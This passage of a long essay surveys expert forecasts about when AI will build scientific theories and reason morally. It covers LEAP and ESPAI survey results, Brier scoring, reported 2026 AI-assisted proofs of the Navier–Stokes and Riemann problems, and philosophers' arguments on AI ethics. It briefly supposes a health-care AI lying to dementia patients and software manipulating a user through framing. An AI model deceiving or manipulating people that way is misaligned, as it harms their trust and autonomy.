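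Both claims are about the systems of 2025, and neither Wolf nor Li ruled out that later systems would do better. Researchers can test Li's claim, and Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, offers a possible reason it might be true. He told Scientific American that human researchers draw on lived experience to work out basic principles, while AI has only second-hand information about the world, from its data. Yolanda Gil thinks that what AI lacks is instead the ability to evaluate and revise its own reasoning, and that Nobel-worthy discoveries will remain distant if language models continue to crowd out other research.

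The LEAP panel as a whole was split on this. The organisers asked what share of the panel would, by the end of 2030, regard various weaknesses as serious limitations of the best AI systems. The median expert's answer was 50% for limited ability to generalise, 55% for poor metacognition (a system's grasp of what it does and doesn't know) and 30% for shallow reasoning. The typical expert therefore expected AI to reason well by 2030, but expected about half the panel to still consider it seriously limited in handling unfamiliar problems. Theory building depends heavily on the ability to handle such problems.

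Mayland pointed to Moravec's paradox as a consideration on the other side. The paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks people find very hard can be easy for machines, and vice versa. People regard inventing a theory as the highest form of human thought because so few of them can do it, but that rarity is weak evidence of how difficult it will be for a computer.

### How fast experiments can run

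Amodei, though optimistic, devotes part of his essay to why even a brilliant theorist may have to wait for evidence. Cells divide and animals grow at their own pace, some experiments have to follow others, and a particle accelerator takes years to build. These delays are partly why he allowed biology five to ten years rather than one, though he expects AI to find ways around many of them, for instance through better instruments and simulations.

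Among the experts who forecast drug sales for LEAP, optimists thought that AI would shorten the cycle of designing, making and testing a compound. Pessimists replied that approval by American regulators typically takes more than ten years, and that early AI-discovered drugs had unusually high success rates in the first phase of trials but only ordinary ones in the second.

Slow experiments can delay the acceptance of a theory long after it has been written down. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first measured the predicted bending of starlight during an eclipse in 1919. They did not detect gravitational waves, which the theory also predicted, until 2015. Even if an AI invented a correct theory next year, slow experiments could easily prevent anyone from knowing it was correct for a decade. Two experts who agree about the technology could therefore give dates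 ten years apart, because one means when the AI writes the theory down and the other means when physicists accept it. The AI Futures Project largely avoids this problem by forecasting AI research, which is a reason not to apply its dates to physics or medicine.

### How much weight to give company leaders

The leaders of AI laboratories have mostly predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but most of Murphy and colleagues' panel rejected such short timelines. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all have a commercial interest in being believed, because their companies need enormous sums from investors or a parent company, and it is easier to raise money for AI that will soon outperform Nobel laureates than for a good assistant. But they have also seen systems that outsiders have not, so their forecasts still provide real information.

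This remark was the largest single factor in Mayland's forecast. For him, a question about mathematics had become one about whether Hassabis was "a serious person or not". He was surprised that the rest of the panel seemed to have given the remark so little weight. Some of them may never have come across it.

The critics also have a stake in the debate. Li runs World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional space and stands to gain if investors conclude that language models are not enough. Marcus has argued for years that deep learning has fundamental limits. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's advances in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

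## How those science forecasts have fared so far

AI systems took part in solving two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems in 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Computers have checked every step of both proofs in Lean. The median LEAP expert had given only a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030. That forecast looks much worse when judged by the proofs than when judged by the rules that LEAP's organisers wrote.

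### Whether the Millennium question has resolved

LEAP's question is still open because a yes depends on the Clay Institute considering a problem solved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a qualifying outlet must have published the solution and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it, in addition to the two-year wait.

OpenAI announced its proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and released the write-up on its own website, which probably isn't a qualifying outlet. Alpöge had no paper to submit and instead posted a four-page note and the proof's source code (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The two-year wait may therefore not have begun for either problem. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in mid-2027, the Clay Institute could recognise it in mid-2029, before LEAP's 2030 deadline. A wait as long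 as Perelman's would delay recognition until 2034 or later.

OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, but this probably won't matter. Perelman refused his, and the Poincaré conjecture still counts as solved.

AI's share of the work is unlikely to be an obstacle either. If the Clay Institute credits people with a solution, the decision passes to LEAP's five mathematicians, who seem very unlikely to vote no on the Riemann hypothesis.

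The stricter Metaculus question, with its median of December 2035, is also open. No peer-reviewed journal has published either proof, and forecasters could disagree about whether the AI was "operating independently". OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes question to different groups of agents. When some agents solved a related problem, the staff moved others to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them among the groups. A professor who gave a doctoral student this much help would probably still call the thesis the student's own, but wouldn't say the student had worked independently.

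### The Brier scores

A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the event happens, a 20% forecast scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and a 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The table gives the scores for either outcome for the median expert and for Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who had studied the Clay Institute's rules.

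| Forecaster | By the end of | Probability | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Median expert | 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Median expert | 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Mayland | 2027 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Mayland | 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Mayland | 2040 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If a proof found by AI is enough, the answer is already yes for all three dates. The median expert's Brier score, where lower is better, then averages 0.54, about twice as bad as answering 50% each time. Superforecasters did no better, since their median for 2030 was 20.5%. Under the written rules, however, the two-year wait makes a no for 2027 almost certain. The median expert would then score 0.01 for that year, even though AI had solved two of the problems by then.

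Mayland chose 2% for 2027 because he had read the two-year rule, so giving him a score of 0.96 would be unfair. The 2040 forecasts are the fairest to compare, since fourteen years should be enough for any committee. A yes by 2040 now seems very likely, and would give the median expert a respectable score and Mayland a very good one.

Suppose someone really was forecasting when AI would find such a proof, and gave a 20% chance by the end of 2030, with success equally likely in each year. That implies a chance of about 4% in any one year, and a forecast of 10% by the end of 2027 implies nearly the same. OpenAI announced its solution a week short of a year after the survey closed, and Alpöge released his less than eleven weeks later. A forecaster who expected neither for years should conclude that something in her picture of AI was wrong, not just that she was unlucky. Events with a 4% chance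 do happen, though, and the two successes are not independent evidence, since both came from the same rapid improvement in models.

### Why the first questions to settle mislead

A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve yes years early, but it usually can't resolve no until the deadline passes. Early results therefore include a disproportionate share of yeses, which makes forecasters look too cautious even if they aren't.

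If forecasters give each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and exactly 20 do happen, perhaps five will have happened by the end of 2026. A journalist who scores only the settled questions at that point will get an average of 0.64, because all five events were given a 20% chance and all five happened. In 2031 she can score all 100, and the average will be (20 × 0.64 + 80 × 0.04) / 100 = 0.16, the lowest possible when every event is given the same probability.

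People also tend to look up old forecasts after something dramatic has happened. In clearthis and Caracoa's Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 forecasters gave a median of 1% to this happening before July 2025. They were right, with a score of 0.0001, but an article about that result seems very unlikely. If the Navier–Stokes proof counts as the next solution to a Millennium problem, the 38% forecast on isinlor's question about whether AI would find that solution will score 0.38, which is much more likely to attract attention.

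LEAP's 2027 date is a partial exception to this bias, because the two-year rule effectively settled the answer as no before the deadline. LEAP could therefore soon have a settled question that makes the experts look much better than they deserve. The best remedy is to wait until the deadline and score every question, including the dull ones. Until then, it is fairer to compare what has happened with what a forecast implied would have happened by now, as with the 4% above.

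### Benchmarks, surveys and company targets

Other forecasts suggest that the experts really were too cautious. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long passages). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a later example. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

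This result is less dramatic than it sounds because the set had only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. A score of 33% means five correct answers, and the forecast of 14% means about two. The same bias also applies here. Because the best score on record can't fall, an underestimate can come to light at any time, but an overestimate can only come to light at the deadline.

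The ESPAI researchers did worst. Between 2023 and 2024, their forecast for long-unsolved mathematics problems moved from 2050 to about 2054, further from the actual date. They also did not expect AI to prove theorems fit for top journals until 2045. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), OpenAI released hundreds of major proofs at once in October 2026, including one on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that would have merited a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, if a person had produced it. Terence Tao, himself a Fields medallist, called that proof the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years. He predicted that people and AI might together prove the full hypothesis by 2050, but Alpöge released his proof within weeks.

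Google DeepMind did not solve a Millennium problem by the middle of 2026, the later end of Hassabis's forecast. Soon afterwards OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, the problem the press had linked to his remark. Hassabis was wrong about DeepMind, but his remark was better as a forecast about AI than almost anything from the panel. This supports Mayland's decision to take him seriously, but it doesn't show that people inside AI companies know what their next model will do. OpenAI's Noam Brown said of the decision to try all the open Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any", as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

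OpenAI has met at least some of its own targets for 2026. The "novel insights" that Altman predicted and the "very small discoveries" that the company predicted have both arrived, and "very small" now seems a great understatement. In mathematics, the "more significant discoveries" that OpenAI expected in 2028 and beyond have arrived too. Its goal of an intern-level research assistant by September is harder to judge because the company never published a test for it. No intern could have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, but most interns do messier work that no proof checker can verify.

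Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could" arrive as early as 2026, so no outcome that year can refute his forecast. AI has met one part of his description, proving unsolved theorems. Showing that it meets the other part, being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, would require evidence from biology and other experimental sciences, which the proofs don't provide.

### Whether the proofs contain new concepts

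Many of the LEAP panellists who gave low probabilities had argued that the Millennium problems needed new concepts, which AI would not be able to form. As late as February 2026, the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that "at the moment" AI was "not so good at making a creative leap". AI has now solved two of the problems, so either it can form such concepts or the problems needed fewer of them than those panellists thought. Anyone forecasting whether AI can build scientific theories needs to know which explanation is right.

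For Navier–Stokes, the main concept came from people. The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If the fluid has velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, and an outside force f acts on it, then in suitable units

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the effects of pressure, internal friction and the outside force. A mathematician can write down a motion whose speed becomes infinite at some moment, then use the equation to calculate the force it would need. Usually that force becomes infinite or jagged too, so the fluid has not broken down by itself. OpenAI's agents found a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin thread while the huge terms in the equation cancel almost exactly, so the force stays smooth.

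Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already worked out most of this strategy, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Starting with Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation, they built singularities from an infinite cascade of layers, each well behaved. The layers' combined force was too rough to meet the prize conditions. The AI completed their approach by making the force smooth, a step hard enough to have stopped everyone else. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

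It is also unclear how much the AI's proof depended on a rival team's work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been using OpenAI's tools, among others, on closely related problems. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. This would be leakage, which occurs when training data contains answers or knowledge that a test assumes the model lacks. OpenAI considers this unlikely and points out that the two teams' proofs differ significantly.

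The disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, in May 2026, is better evidence that AI can form concepts. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model showed that it grows faster than he thought. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, regards this as real conceptual progress, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese article about whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's. He thinks the model introduced some small new abstractions and did not simply search by brute force. He adds that it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and did not make the kind of sudden connection between seemingly unrelated things that Einstein made.

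Combining existing ideas shouldn't disqualify a discovery, though. Einstein took the mathematics of curved space from earlier mathematicians, above all Bernhard Riemann, and added the idea that it described gravity. General relativity was a bigger advance than the unit distance disproof, and it also required Einstein to decide what a piece of mathematics meant in the physical world, which the model never had to do.

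### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann proof is the hardest to assess because nobody, including Alpöge, understands it yet. It is 17 million lines of Lean. According to TechSpot, he had AI write it out in ordinary language and called the result, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, an "unreadable travesty". He plans to write a proper account once he can simplify the argument.

The proof's correctness is no longer in doubt. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks that volunteers completed within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different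 programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

In *After Math*, the philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. The two used to come together, because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first seeing why the theorem was true. With AI, the first can now exist without the second. De Toffoli and Duede were writing about Navier–Stokes, for which OpenAI had at least supplied a manuscript, and they concluded that OpenAI had given an answer but not yet a solution. Their argument fits the Riemann proof much better. They quote the Clay Institute's explanation that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also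 understanding".

They acknowledge that the opposite failure is at least as serious. The geometer William Thurston once gave mathematicians a major insight with incomplete proofs, and critics complained that this could block progress instead of inspiring it. That problem won't arise with the Riemann hypothesis.

Their argument is convincing as an account of what mathematicians want, but it doesn't show that the proof contains no explanation. Kepler's law doesn't include the reason planets obey it, whereas the Lean code contains every step of the reasoning, so any new concepts must be in it too. The library depends directly only on Mathlib, so it has to define every other object it uses. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 modules in it, against 8,322 files for Mathlib itself. Many of these modules may only put known mathematics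 into Lean for the first time. But finding a new definition that thousands of steps depend on and that helps with other problems would be strong evidence that AI can form concepts. If people find only a vast assembly of known techniques, that would be evidence that proving the hypothesis took persistent work more than new ideas.

Early signs are ambiguous. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof appears to use the full power of the Langlands program, which mathematicians have been developing for decades to connect number theory with other fields. That suggests the proof relies on known techniques, but Tao based his remark on a very early look.

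Tao lists OpenAI's result as the least "digested" of three from that week. The most digested is a human-readable proof, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu with heavy help from AI, that a frictionless fluid can develop a singularity without any outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of the same result for fluids with friction ranks between the two. It goes further than OpenAI's because it needs no outside force. Its strategy is broadly clear and begins with a numerical approximation, much as some of LEAP's optimists had expected. So proofs can be more or less intelligible, and people can make them easier to understand later.

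However, they may have less reason to. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

### Results in physics and biology

The Navier–Stokes result shows that a set of nineteenth-century equations has a surprising consequence, but it doesn't offer a new physical theory. Physicists have sometimes taken an infinity in their equations as a sign that they need a better theory. They already have one for fluids, which accounts for the molecules that the Navier–Stokes equations leave out by treating a fluid as perfectly smooth. Tao did not expect an answer either way to change weather or climate models much.

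It is hard to find anything from 2026 in physics or biology that comes closer to a theory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which mostly describes the previous year, reports that few AI discoveries have been experimentally confirmed. Its best example is Google's AI Co-Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, which researchers have validated in three areas of biomedicine. It also mentions a fully AI-generated paper that passed peer review at a workshop. A confirmed hypothesis in biomedicine is valuable, but it is only about as close to a theory as Zou's idea about dying immune cells.

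The bet between Marcus and Brundage has a year left. Its item on paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries is the closest any of these forecasts comes to theory building. Brundage could cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as such a discovery, but Marcus could reply that there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and that nobody can yet name a paradigm the proof has shifted.

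## What experts have forecast about AI moral reasoning

No survey seems to have asked experts when AI will reason about right and wrong as well as an ordinary adult or a professional ethicist. That question is also less clearly defined than when a Millennium Prize Problem will be solved. There are two small online forecasts about AI and philosophy, and several large surveys on related subjects that could easily be mistaken for forecasts of moral reasoning. We mostly have to infer what experts expect from their arguments, which rarely include a date.

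### The closest forecasts

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about 39 tasks, none of which involves a moral judgment. The closest is giving good answers to questions with "no definite correct answers", but it covers only factual questions, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor. The researchers' date for machines that outperform people at every task, 2047, should cover moral advice too. But Grace and colleagues asked them to ignore tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, so a respondent could reasonably have left out most moral judgments.

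Another survey asked about wisdom only in combination with other abilities. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) recounts that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked experts when AI would be much smarter than the smartest people at almost everything. His definition included "general wisdom", social skills and scientific creativity, so respondents could not indicate that they expected AI to excel at science soon but never become wise.

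The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 definition of AGI for the LEAP panel has a similar gap. It is based on economically useful tasks and does not name moral reasoning. The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, therefore covers the moral reasoning that hospital ethicists are paid to do, but not the daughter's unpaid decision about what to tell her father.

The most direct forecast comes from a Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024). By November 2025, 44 users had answered, and they gave a yes an 11% chance. The question belongs to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* series (2024), in which forecasters generally assume that AGI has not caused human extinction, so fear of extinction probably doesn't explain the low figure. The word "solved" might explain it, because it suggests that nothing important remains to be done. A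 forecaster could expect AI to out-argue every living ethicist and still answer 11%. Philosophical competence also includes much besides ethics.

The other forecast is a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. In *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, traders put the chance of a yes at 15%. The market's creator planned to recruit three judges who had studied philosophy. Each would rank one AI idea, picked by a person as the most promising, against three ideas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The market resolves to yes if at least two judges rank the AI's idea above last place. If each judge does so with probability p, and the judges decide independently, the chance of a yes is 3p² − 2p³. A price of 15% corresponds to a p of about one in four. An AI idea as good as the encyclopedia's would have a p of three in four, which makes a yes 84%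 likely. The traders therefore had a low opinion of AI's originality in philosophy, but the market didn't measure moral reasoning, which doesn't require a new idea in the daughter's case.

### Four different questions about AI and ethics

Suppose a company sells the speaker by the father's bed. Experts have answered large surveys on questions like whether the company designed it for his good, whether the daughter will lose her own judgment after years of relying on it, and whether the reasons it gives her are the real ones. Large surveys have not asked them whether its advice is well reasoned.

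Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm*, published with Elon University in 2021, reports a survey of 602 technologists, researchers, policy people and activists from the summer of 2020. Asked whether most AI systems in organisations would "employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good" by 2030, 68% said no and 32% said yes. The sample was not random, and Pew warns against generalising the result beyond the respondents. Those who worried mostly cited profit, state control and the lack of agreement about what ethical AI would be. These answers are about how AI will be designed, and don't forecast that it will reason badly about morality. A company could use a system with superb moral reasoning to sell people insurance they don't need, and a good spam filter serves the public without any moral reasoning.

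A few respondents did comment on what AI could do. Jamais Cascio, of the Institute for the Future, gave the dementia case as an example, imagining a health-care AI that lies to patients to avoid distressing them again with the news that their spouses died long ago. He expected designers to build explicit ethics into AI mainly for clear-cut situations, and doubted that AI could reliably or consistently handle a problem nobody can quantify. Language models now routinely respond to such problems in ordinary language, so only his doubt about reliability and consistency is still worth testing.

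Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025) reported the views of more than 300 experts on how AI would change people by 2035. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035*, 45% expected more negative than positive change in human "empathy and moral judgment", and 12% expected more positive change. The rest mostly expected an even mix or little change. American adults were more pessimistic in Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035*, with 49% expecting more negative change and 8% more positive. Giacomo Mazzone, of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, expects many people to use AI as a shortcut to moral decisions without knowing how it reaches them. People could do this even if the AI's advice were bad, but good advice would make it more tempting.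 Forecasts that human moral judgment will decline are therefore compatible with forecasts that AI moral reasoning will improve.

The same experts were more positive about AI's effect on human decision-making and problem-solving. In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, 58.3% of experts expected AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 36.9% of the public. This doesn't contradict the worry about moral judgment, because difficult decisions include non-moral ones, such as choosing a mortgage.

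In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 912 researchers judged how likely it was that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Of these, 26% thought it very unlikely, 35% unlikely, 20% about even, 15% likely and 5% very likely (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). "Very likely" meant a chance above 90%, so it would be wrong to report that 5% said yes and the rest said no.

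The questionnaire also specified that a decision didn't have to be correct for its stated reasons to be true. A system could accurately report bad reasons, or make a good decision and give false reasons for it. The forecast still bears on moral competence, which requires deciding for the right reasons. If most of these researchers are right, users in 2028 won't be able to confirm that a system is morally competent by reading its explanations. For 2043, the median respondent gave about an even chance that at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately.

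### Whether moral reasoning comes with general intelligence

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that if people have some moral knowledge, AI should be able to get at least as much. Evolution favoured people who had descendants, not people who were right about ethics, but it gave them general reasoning ability and intuitions, and philosophical knowledge followed as a by-product. AI developers are also building general reasoning ability, and unlike evolution, they can aim directly for good philosophy.

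Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't say when. On this view, even an AI that missed the right answers would probably come closer to them than people do. Progress could also be fast, because philosophy doesn't require waiting for cells to divide or building a particle accelerator.

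Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges the argument's weak point, which is that careful reasoning may only make a thinker more consistent. A merchant in a slave-trading port in 1750 could remove every contradiction from his opinions and become a more consistent defender of the trade. An AI also needs good starting points, and it gets them from human writing, which includes both the merchant's letters and the abolitionists' pamphlets. Today's models have picked up some good ones, since their answers treat pointless, intense pain as bad.

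If the argument is correct, a model that gets better at mathematics and coding should also get better at ethics without any training in it. A developer could check this by comparing versions of one model before and after training on mathematics alone. Comparing commercial chatbots would be much less informative, because companies also train them on how to answer moral questions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that most existing tests focus on whether models match human judgments. A rising score might therefore only mean that the model has become better at predicting those judgments.

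Marcel Fafchamps, a Stanford economist who took part in the Pew canvass, had a narrower hope, that AI could offer more coherent ethical judgment than people who react emotionally. His example was a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. He thought people would judge the death differently if the victim had been a new bride, a pregnant woman or a drug offender, even though no driver could have known. Fafchamps considers this a mistake. Researchers can easily test whether an AI makes the same mistake by varying such details and checking whether its verdict changes.

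But philosophers have long disagreed about moral luck, the question of whether outcomes beyond a person's control can affect how much blame that person deserves. Many people blame a drunk driver who kills a child far more than one who happens to get home safely. Researchers who mark an AI down for sharing this judgment are assuming that Fafchamps is right.

### Advice based on the user's own values

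In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed software that would apply each user's own principles, which puts off the question of whose values are right. The user would state her values, and the system would gather the relevant facts, work out which option fits best, and help her bring her principles and intuitions into line. They modeled it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, who would give everyone the same verdict, their system would give verdicts that depend on the user's values.

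The proposal assumes that people often go wrong through ignorance, bias and inconsistency rather than through bad values, and that software would be less prone to all three. This is plausible for many everyday decisions. It works less well for the daughter, who values both honesty and kindness but doesn't know how much each should count this morning. If the system needs those weights before it can advise her, she has to solve the problem first. And when a person's values are bad, a system that follows them faithfully makes things worse. It would have helped the merchant of 1750 trade in slaves in a way that was consistent with his principles.

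Giubilini and Savulescu did not forecast when anyone would build such an adviser, but they expected it to strengthen people's moral autonomy. Mazzone expects nearly the opposite. Researchers could find out who is right by giving an adviser to half of a large group for a year, taking it away, and comparing how both halves handle new dilemmas. They could also ask people in both halves whether they still stand by the choices they made during the year. The answers would at least show whether the adviser had served people's own values, and researchers would not have to decide which choices were right.

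### Why ethics might lag behind mathematics

Other experts expect moral reasoning to arrive late because developers have no equivalent of a proof checker to train it with. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital currency, considers automating philosophy one of the hardest problems in AI safety. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview from June 2026, he discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their coding, mathematics and science. Dai has long argued that philosophers can't say what makes a philosophical argument good, which would explain why nobody can write a checker for ethics. Commercial incentives probably add to the lag, since far more companies will pay for working code than for better ethical theories.

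In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, explains why the lack of quick answers is a bigger problem in ethics than in other subjects. Nobody can yet grade a forecast about 2040, but a developer can train a model on forecasts that can be checked next month and hope that the skill carries over. In ethics, Carlsmith writes, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". We can observe which views people come to share, but not whether those views are right.

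Carlsmith still thinks that sufficiently advanced AI will probably become capable of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, but he worries more about whether it will be disposed to do philosophy that way. He expects the capability because an AI better than humans at everything will be better at philosophy too. That is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict when the capability will arrive, and Carlsmith allows that it might come later than people need it.

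His main example of this need is manipulation. Suppose the speaker's software can predict that the daughter will agree to a plan if it is described one way and refuse if it is described another way. Asking her which description is fair doesn't solve the problem, because the wording of that question could also settle her answer. The system needs sound judgment about what counts as manipulating her long before anyone has solved ethics.

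How far AI lags in ethics may also depend on what moral truth is. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral truth consists of what people would value under ideal conditions, AI should find it easier to discover, because that is a matter of fact that someone could in principle check. Carlsmith is concerned by a similar possibility. If human ethics depends on accidents of human psychology, an AI may not learn it from mathematics and science, where any intelligent species might reach the same methods. Developers might have to teach it human habits of reflection. Both can be right, because moral truth could be easier to find for a system that looks for it even if ordinary training might not make a system look.

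The best reply to the argument from missing feedback is that people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train better systems, those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. The plan fails if systems can become more skilled at reasoning without getting closer to the truth. For example, a perfect follower of Kant and a perfect utilitarian might be equally skilled and never agree.

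Carl Shulman has suggested a different approach, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising. Developers would train many systems with different habits of reasoning, some relying more on intuition and others more on simplicity. They would then test which habits do best on questions with checkable answers, and use the systems with those habits to answer moral questions. This depends on the same habits working well for both kinds of question, and the habits that help a system predict elections may not help it much in judging whether people should keep promises to the dead.

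If Dai is right to worry, AI should improve more in subjects where answers can be checked than in philosophy with each new generation of models. As he would expect, AI's most famous results of 2026 were proofs, and nobody would know how to announce a comparable result in ethics. The *AI philosophy competition*, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, is a small test of his worry. It stopped taking entries on 31 October 2026 and will announce its results at the end of January. Of its $11,000 in prizes, $5,000 is for creative methods. One early commenter predicted that the winning methods would mostly patch faults that AI companies will fix anyway. If so, AI's philosophical ability is improving along with its other abilities, which would be evidence against a lasting lag.

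The Leiter Reports blog post *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) called the judges good but noted that they lean towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where language models might do better. A brilliant winning paper on decision theory would be little evidence of how well AI can advise the daughter.

### Whether a machine without feelings can reason morally

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, denies that better training could make an unfeeling machine a moral agent. *Moral Zombies* (2021) uses the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. She argues that acting for moral reasons requires valuing things, which a being without feelings can't do. In her view, someone who has never felt pain doesn't understand what it means to inflict it. She describes an algorithm's "values" as at most items on a list with numbers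 attached, and concludes that an algorithm can be neither autonomous nor accountable.

Her argument rules out future machines only if they also feel nothing, and philosophers disagree about whether that will be so. In a survey of philosophers, about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. Metaculus users had expected about 53%, on a question by Pablo (2019), *PhilPapers survey mini series consciousness of future AI systems*. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if moral insight requires consciousness, people should build conscious AI and ask it. That would raise another moral problem, because the AI they build to consult might be able to suffer.

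One can also accept Véliz's conclusion about moral agency and still expect a machine to reason well about morality. People born unable to feel physical pain know that it is wrong to break someone's arm, and can explain why, because others have told them what pain is like. They do have other feelings, so the comparison with machines is incomplete. But their case shows that testimony can replace at least some experience, and language models have a great deal of testimony to learn from.

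No test of behaviour could refute Véliz's argument, because a zombie would pass every test that a person would. A weaker version, that a lack of feeling leads to bad judgments, can be tested. If it is true, models should do worst in cases that depend on what an experience is like, especially when few people have written about that experience. A case about an unusual side effect of a new drug would therefore be a better test than the father's case, because carers have written a lot about repeated grief in dementia.

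Accountability is a separate issue, and it matters more for deciding who should have the final say than for judging whether advice is good. A doctor who gives terrible advice can lose her licence. A language model faces no such penalty, though people can hold the company behind it responsible. But good advice can come from a source that nobody can hold accountable, such as a book whose author died a century ago. A hospital could conclude that an AI system reasons better than its ethics committee and still insist that the committee sign the decision.

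A person who agrees with Véliz might give a 0% chance that AI will ever "reason morally" but a 90% chance that ethicists will one day prefer its advice to their colleagues' in a blind comparison. If a quarter of an expert panel thought this way, the panel's average probability for "AI will reason morally" could not exceed 75%, however good the advice became.

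## Testing moral reasoning by comparison with people

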